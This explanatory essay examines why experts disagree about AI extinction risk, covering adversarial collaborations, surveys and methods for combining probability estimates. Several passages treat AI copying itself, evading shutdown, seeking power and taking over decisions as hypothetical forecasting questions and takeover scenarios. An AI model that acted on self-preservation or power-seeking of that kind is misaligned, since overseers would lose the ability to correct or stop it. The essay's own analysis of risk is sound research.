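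Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. When the organisers asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side, each group's account of the other's case mostly matched the other group's own. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, but few people who argue about AI risk will ever spend even 80 hours on the other side's case.

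Opponents in other adversarial collaborations also seldom convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports the answers of 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Measuring a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The answer to a good crux has to be able to change somebody's estimate a lot, and both answers have to be reasonably likely. The institute's measure of informativeness combines these two requirements.

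The measure starts from how uncertain a person is. For a probability $p$, the uncertainty is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. Suppose somebody puts the risk at $u$ and gives a question a chance $c$ of a "yes". Their estimate would become $u_1$ after a "yes" and $u_0$ after a "no". The share of their uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove is

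$$1-\frac{c\,H(u_1)+(1-c)\,H(u_0)}{H(u)}$$

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The answer would remove

$$1-\frac{0.35\times 0.593+0.65\times 0.435}{0.500}\approx 0.02$$

or 2% of her uncertainty. This may sound tiny, but it was about as good as the best questions for the worried group as a whole. An event that would raise Alice's estimate to 90% but that she thought had only a one in a thousand chance of happening would score about 0.2%. A question scores zero if neither answer matters. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the case of a participant who saw a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 but would keep a risk estimate of 3% whether or not it happened.

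#### The best shared crux

The question whose answer would most reduce the two sides' disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. The 2026 break-ins alone don't answer it, because a "yes" requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. After a "yes" they would be about 30 percentage points apart, and after a "no" about 19. If "yes" has a 22% chance, which lies between their two forecasts, the expected gap is

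$$0.22\times 30.3+0.78\times 19.2\approx 21.6$$

points. It is now 22.7, so the answer would close about 5% of it. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that evaluators find nothing and the worried participant relaxes. After a "yes", the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold rise that still leaves a very low estimate.

The 5% figure is for one question, and nobody asked the participants how they would react to several surprises at once, so the events of the next few years could close more of the gap. People also predict their own reactions badly. After ten minutes considering what they would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, worried participants raised their median estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, lower than where they had started.

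#### Questions from interviews

For McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, the institute interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named events that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, and how much they would change it. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the estimate that follows from each. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters then made the forecasts needed to score them. These scored highest in a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites:

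| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.6% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.4% |

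The best question from the websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. But with an average over eight people, one forecaster with an unusually strong reaction can raise a question's ranking.

The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most useful. The specialists also found these useful, along with questions about alignment, such as whether anyone will have built an aligned AGI by 2070. Similarly, in the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' top five cruxes had nothing in common except questions about whether their own peers would change their minds. Research that settles the main question for one side may therefore not change the other side's views. However, most of the specialists in the interviews were worried (13 of the 21 put the probability of extinction above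 10%) and most of the superforecasters weren't, so the difference could come from their views on risk or from their training.

### Knowledge or self-selection

Sceptics outside such projects may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work or study in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

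Respondents' answers to nine statements about AI tended to follow one of two patterns. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two patterns overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

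Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to reject the claim that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak ($r=-0.23$), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The 21% described in the abstract as having heard of instrumental convergence are those who knew it fairly well or better.

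Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None had a clear effect on opinions. This is only weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because just 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, and people learn little from a short extract.

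The safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of the correlation on their own. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3, a difference of 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess but not an extravagant one. Since they made up 9.3% of the sample, this would give a correlation of about

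$$-(0.093\times 0.907\times 1.45\times 1.5)\approx -0.18$$

even if familiarity made no difference among the safety researchers or among everybody else. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, the same one that supported the survey.

Self-selection therefore seems the better explanation of Field's result. The adversarial collaboration supports this, since its sceptics learned the arguments well and hardly changed their estimates. But the organisers had picked those sceptics for their low estimates, and people who have never heard the arguments may be easier to persuade. A sceptic could also argue that a lack of knowledge explains worry rather than doubt, because Field's most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

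### Facts, forecasts and values

People may also disagree because they want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers science and technology. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from episodes released between 2018 and 2026, and to split each argument into five kinds of claims. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

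| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5% | about 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about forecasts or cause and effect, which took up a much smaller share of the guests' discussion. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but their probability estimates are at opposite ends of the published range. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. One such countermeasure would be personal AI assistants that block manipulation the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure allows no second try, and that permanent safety would require the most complex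 software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

The finding has several weaknesses. Guests on one podcast aren't a sample of informed opinion, and what they say to an audience may differ from what persuaded them. The language models had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, and values are the premises speakers most often leave unstated. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. However, the same method found values behind about a third of the disagreements over AI companionship, so it can detect them when they matter.

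The result may reflect the topic more than a lack of moral disagreement among the guests. Almost everyone thinks extinction is bad, so differences in values can have little effect on an argument about whether it will happen. They can matter more to whether a future run by AI would be a catastrophe, a question Carlsmith considered largely ethical. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support, but it asked mainly for forecasts, so it was not much of a test for moral conflict either.

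### How well the evidence supports each cause

**Differing definitions** explain some of the gaps between figures in the press, but little of the disagreement between people answering the same question. The participants in the adversarial collaboration all used one definition of existential catastrophe. When the organisers asked instead about a looser definition, AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median rose about eightfold to 1%, while the worried group's median was 32%.

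**Differing evidence** is also a weak explanation, since the two groups had the same material and the podcast guests seldom disagreed about current facts. There was disagreement, however, about what an event would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year before 2070. Ten participants said it would be higher, eight said lower and four said unchanged, and both groups were split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

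**Different starting assumptions** are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everybody, and worried participants thought it was that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than they are.

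The groups' long-run forecasts fit this account. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use what it had built. The next table shows when each group expected AI to cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

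| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is about how quickly the danger arrives. The evidence that assumptions cause the disagreement still comes mainly from what 22 people wrote, and a belief in slow change could be a conclusion they had reached about AI rather than an assumption they started with.

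**Trust in long arguments** has fairly good support from the same small group. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, and several dismissed theory about AI as thought experiments. But they used long arguments too. Three said their main disagreement with the worried participants was that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Worried participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about which outcome needs every step. The podcast offers only slight support, since pessimistic conclusions there rested on barely more premises on average (5.85) than optimistic ones (5.47).

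**Social influence** clearly plays some part, but nobody has measured how much. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would make no difference to them, and they cared more about what other superforecasters would think. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than simply conform. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell people that a respected colleague had changed their estimate, give the reasons to only half of them, and see whether the reasons made any difference.

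## How to combine and compare optimistic and pessimistic ranges

Two people can agree on every separate judgement about AI and still report different overall risks if they combine those judgements differently. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless they have a cited source.

### An optimist and a pessimist

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each answer four questions. Will very capable AI arrive soon? If so, will takeoff be fast? If so, will alignment fail? And if all that happens, will companies and governments fail to coordinate?

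| Question | Optimist | Pessimist | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 20% | 80% | 4 | 26% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 60% | 3 | 20% |
| Alignment failure | 10% | 70% | 7 | 36% |
| Coordination failure | 30% | 80% | 2.7 | 18% |
| All four | 0.12% | 27% | 224 | 100% |

The pessimist's product is 224 times the optimist's. The last column uses logarithms to divide that gap among the four questions, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. The share for alignment is

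$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 224} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. The two people are 60 percentage points apart on both timelines and alignment, but alignment accounts for more of the gap because the ratio between their answers is larger.

Agreeing on one question would still leave the optimist's and pessimist's totals far apart. If the optimist accepted the pessimist's figure for alignment, the optimist's total would rise from 0.12% to 0.84%. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's figure instead, the pessimist's total would fall from 27% to 3.8%. In either case, the pessimist's total would be 32 times the optimist's.

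### Routes that a single product leaves out

The 0.12% and 27% figures cover only one route to catastrophe, in which AI arrives soon and takes off fast, and both alignment and coordination fail. Catastrophe could also follow a slow takeoff, and a slow takeoff is too likely to cover with a small allowance like the one Carlsmith made for other routes.

It is better to give each route its own column. This example assumes that very capable AI arrives and that a catastrophe requires both alignment failure and coordination failure.

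| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this takeoff | 30% | 70% |
| Alignment failure, given this takeoff | 40% | 20% |
| Coordination failure, given this takeoff | 80% | 50% |
| This takeoff and both failures | 9.6% | 7% |

If the two failures are independent once the speed of takeoff is known, the total is

$$0.3\times0.4\times0.8+0.7\times0.2\times0.5=0.166$$

or 16.6%. A fast takeoff is more than three times as dangerous here (32% against 10%), but a slow one is so much more likely that it still contributes 42% of the total risk.

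The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a catastrophe requires both failures. If either were enough, the same inputs would give 68%. That is surely too high, since careful governments might contain a misaligned system and a race between companies might end safely. But 16.6% is probably too low for a person who holds these views, since some alignment failures could be fatal despite good coordination. Two people who gave identical answers to every question in the table could reach estimates that differ fourfold if one assumed that both failures were necessary and the other assumed that either was enough.

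### Stacking the worst cases

Analysts often produce a range by multiplying all the low figures together and then all the high ones. Whether the result is too wide or too narrow depends on how the factors are related.

Someone torn between the optimist and the pessimist in the first example might give each an even chance of having the right figure on each question. If their doubts about the four questions are unrelated, there are 16 equally likely combinations. One gives 27%, one gives 0.12%, and the other 14 fall between 0.32% and 10%, so the stacked range makes this person look much more uncertain than they are. The exaggeration gets worse when each factor's range is wider. If each of four unrelated factors has a 10% chance of exceeding its "high" figure, the chance that all four do so is one in 10,000.

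Suppose that all four doubts come from one question, such as whether AI research will soon run without people. Then either the optimist is right about all four or the pessimist is. This person gives the 27% an even chance of being the right figure, so it is no longer a remote worst case.

Stacking can even put the top of the range too low. Say that somebody's highest credible figures are 40% for alignment failure and 50% for coordination failure, which multiply to 20%. If the same haste causes both, every alignment failure might come with a coordination failure, and the chance of both would be 40%. On the other hand, visible alignment failures might frighten governments into cooperating, in which case the two would seldom happen together. For any two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

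$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

so 40% and 50% allow anything from zero to 40%. To narrow this down, the forecaster has to say how likely coordination failure is in the cases where alignment fails.

### Averages and medians of products

The person who is torn between a high and a low answer on each of four unrelated questions has an average total of 4.4% and a median of about 1.8%. The average is higher because a few of the 16 combinations are far above the rest. If the right answers are instead either all high or all low, the average triples to 13.5%, even though the person's answers to the separate questions are the same.

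The same thing happens with real answers. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, uses a survey of 42 people who gave a probability for each step of an argument much like Carlsmith's. Bates simulated thousands of forecasters by drawing each step's answer from a randomly chosen respondent. The typical simulated forecast was 1.6%, using the geometric mean of the odds, and more than half were below 3%. The plain average was about 9.6%. But people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others, and drawing each answer separately ignores that correlation. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the average was 17.3%.

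Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that we should base decisions on the low figure. Suppose you draw a ball from one of two urns without knowing which is which. One has 2 red balls in 100 and the other has 40. Your chance of drawing red is 21%, the average of 2% and 40%. A median of 2% and an average of 10% can both describe the same beliefs correctly, but decisions about how much to spend on prevention should normally use the average.

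Combining two people's estimates raises a similar problem. These are three ways of combining the original optimist and pessimist:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two totals | 13.5% |
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 4.4% |
| Take the geometric mean of the two totals' odds | 2.1% |

The first method makes sense if you think either the optimist or the pessimist is right about everything but can't tell which. The second allows the optimist to be right about alignment and the pessimist about governments. The third multiplies their odds and takes the square root, which suits forecasters who have read the same evidence and judged it differently. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a version of this third method for experts with shared evidence.

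If the experts have separate evidence, no average is right. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and treating these as independent evidence gives a combined figure of 4.2%, lower than either. The reason is that the calculation implicitly starts from 50%, so both experts count as evidence against catastrophe. In general,

$$\text{combined odds}=\frac{\text{odds}_1\times\text{odds}_2}{\text{starting odds}}$$

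If both experts had started from 1% and found separate reasons to go up to 15% and 20%, the combined figure would be 81%. AI forecasters share most of their evidence, so the third method, which gives about 17% here, is much closer to the right figure. The example still shows why people should check where published estimates came from before pooling them.

### Different beliefs behind the same total

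Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a formula that includes two routes to disaster. It concerns transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The four probabilities are:

- $p_1$, that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period
- $p_2$, that it then takes over the most important decisions
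- $p_3$, that its goals are misaligned when it takes over
- $p_4$, that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change

Each probability assumes that events have reached that point. The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

The second term covers an AI that is well-intentioned but later causes harm. For instance, it might keep pursuing growth after people discover that a side effect of growth is killing them.

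Growiec and Prettner then choose values that roughly reproduce the totals attributed to well-known people in an online list.

| Scenario | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Total | Figure to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | Yudkowsky, over 95% |
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | Hendrycks, over 80% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | Kokotajlo, 70% |
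| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | Hinton, 50% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | Bengio, 20% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | Amodei, 10–25% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | Musk, 10–20% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | Superforecasters, 0.38% |
| No Unfriendly AI Gets Built | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | LeCun, under 0.01% |

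The four component values are illustrations, and Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. Some of the totals are also doubtful. For example, the list puts Hinton at 50%, but his figure in August 2026 was 10–20%.

The three scenarios with totals near 20% are the most instructive because they describe very different futures. The next table shows what else each scenario implies, calculated from the same values.

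| Scenario | No transformative AI | AI arrives but doesn't take over | Takeover goes well | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

People with the second and third sets of beliefs could both give an estimate of "about one in five" and still disagree about nearly every policy. Someone with the second set expects humans to stay in charge and should care most about keeping it that way, while someone with the third expects AI to take over and thinks it will probably treat people well.

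In this formula, much of the risk comes from the later failure. If developers made sure that every AI had good goals at the moment of takeover, so that $p_3$ was zero, and $p_4$ stayed the same, the three totals would be 12.5%, 15% and 8%, which is more than half of the original risk in each case. These totals probably overstate the remaining risk, because better alignment methods would lower $p_4$ too.

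Takeoff speed and coordination don't appear in the formula. They can affect the result only through the four probabilities, for example if a treaty lowers $p_1$ or a fast takeoff raises $p_3$. The formula also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much extinction risk a planner who cared only about human welfare would accept for faster growth. In their main case, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and 30% a year with a successful one, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. If the takeover fails, everyone dies at once and welfare falls to zero. The planner should then accept the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

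That answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The model measures this with a number, $\theta$, which economists estimate from the choices people make about money.

| $\theta$ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When $\theta$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. When $\theta$ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and a rich society is already close to it. An acceptable risk of 0.28% means that ordinary growth would provide 99.72% of the welfare that the boom would, so there is very little to gain by taking the risk. When $\theta$ is 1, ordinary growth would provide only about 55%.

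The acceptable risk therefore differs about 160-fold between the first two rows, even though the forecast is the same. Two people with the same p(doom) could still reach opposite conclusions about building the technology. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals find them, but they urge caution about applying such estimates to the survival of humanity. The gamble would also look better if AI cured diseases or prevented pandemics.

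They find a high willingness to pay for safety even when $\theta$ is 1. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year multiplies eightfold in about seven years. People would reach each level of consumption about seven years later than they otherwise would, although for the first seven years they would be poorer than they are today.

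### Whether policymakers should use these numbers

All of these calculations start from probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has estimates good enough to justify government action. They consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. AI extinction has no close precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. Data about AI itself doesn't solve the problem. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would reflect current AI rather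 than the future systems people worry about.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroid impacts because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with the size of the asteroid. No comparable theory covers technological progress and the behaviour of governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record is weak support for a personal judgement about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet the more accurate forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score. This is a strong argument against using track records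 to choose between 1% and one in a million. It is weaker for figures like 27%, which are far above the range where the problem arises.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that forecasters turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would put a techno-optimist's figure about a thousand times lower. Shendruk makes a similar complaint for a general audience, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adding that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

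Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, has a different worry, that even an accurate number might not help. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer. The three scenarios near 20% illustrate the point, since a government can't tell from the total whether to prepare for a takeover or for a long period with humans still in charge.

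#### Decisions imply probabilities

The main reply is that governments have to decide something, and whatever they decide implies a view of the risk. Suppose a policy costs $c$, reduces the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction $r$, and the catastrophe would cost $L$. The policy is worth its cost if the risk $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{rL}$$

A slowdown that would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and cost a hundredth as much as the catastrophe, is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. A government that refuses such a slowdown is acting as though the risk is below 2%, even if no official has estimated it.

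This reply is right that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the judgement. But a refusal doesn't reveal a government's p(doom) either, because the government may think the slowdown wouldn't work, or that it has no right to impose one. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second reason. They say a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. They also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their case because that claim has no precedents or theory behind it either.

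The inequality also shows why they compare some AI arguments to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. As $L$ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so someone who counts everyone who might ever live can use the inequality to justify almost any policy. Gowers avoids this by counting only people alive now, but his argument for mathematical work on AI safety still depends on whether such work could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which may be harder to estimate than the risk itself.

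The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The threshold is a good way to find such policies. If a measure would halve the risk at one-twentieth of the slowdown's cost, its threshold is 0.1%, so both the optimist at 0.12% and the pessimist at 27% should support it, though they would still disagree about the slowdown. The numbers are too rough for fine cost-benefit calculations, but they are good enough to show which decisions the disagreement affects.

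#### Asking about evidence as well

Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. To show why, he describes a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Extrapolating from those three gives a one in three chance of rolling a star, but the actual chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the sides you haven't seen.

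Applied to AI, this splits an opinion into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. In the adversarial collaboration, worried participants began at 25% and sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could in theory see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
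|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

In this version, they disagree only about how much reason there is to feel safe. Lohn doubts that this describes the real participants, who also gave different arguments for expecting catastrophe. The extra questions are still useful, because a 25% estimate that comes mostly from ignorance should change a lot when evidence arrives. But they can't replace the probability, because a government told only that the evidence for a catastrophe was weak and that the catastrophe was almost entirely plausible would still not know whether to pay for the slowdown.

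### A procedure for comparing two views

1. **Match the questions.** Make sure that both people are estimating the same event over the same period, with the same assumption about how governments will respond. Convert the figures if they aren't.
2. **Agree on the routes.** Write down the ways in which the event could happen, including slow ones, and decide which failures have to occur together and which would be enough alone.
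3. **Ask for conditional probabilities.** Each person answers the questions in the same order, assuming each time that the earlier steps have happened.
4. **Check the totals.** Compare each person's calculated total with the figure they would give directly. A large difference means that a route is missing or that they don't believe one of their answers.
5. **Swap one answer at a time.** Put the second person's answer into the first person's calculation and see how far the total moves. For a single chain of steps, logarithms do the same job.
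6. **Ask about the evidence.** For the answer that matters most, ask each person what supports it, what counts against it and how much they don't know.
7. **Compare both totals with a decision.** Work out the level of risk at which a particular policy becomes worthwhile, and see whether the two people are on opposite sides of it.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose Ada holds the views in the earlier table with fast and slow takeoff, which gave 16.6%. Ben puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 60%. He puts the chance of alignment failure at 70% if takeoff is fast and 50% if it is slow. His corresponding estimates for coordination failure are 90% and 70%.

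| Ben's answers in Ada's calculation | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Takeoff speed | 23.2% |
| Alignment failure | 34.3% |
| Coordination failure | 20.6% |
| All three | 51.8% |

Ada and Ben should spend most of their time on alignment, because using Ben's answer there moves Ada's total by nearly 18 points, compared with about 7 for takeoff and 4 for coordination. The three changes, made separately, add up to only 28 points of the 35-point gap between their totals, because each of Ben's answers increases the effect of the others. Both totals are far above 2%, so Ada and Ben already agree on whether to support the slowdown described earlier.
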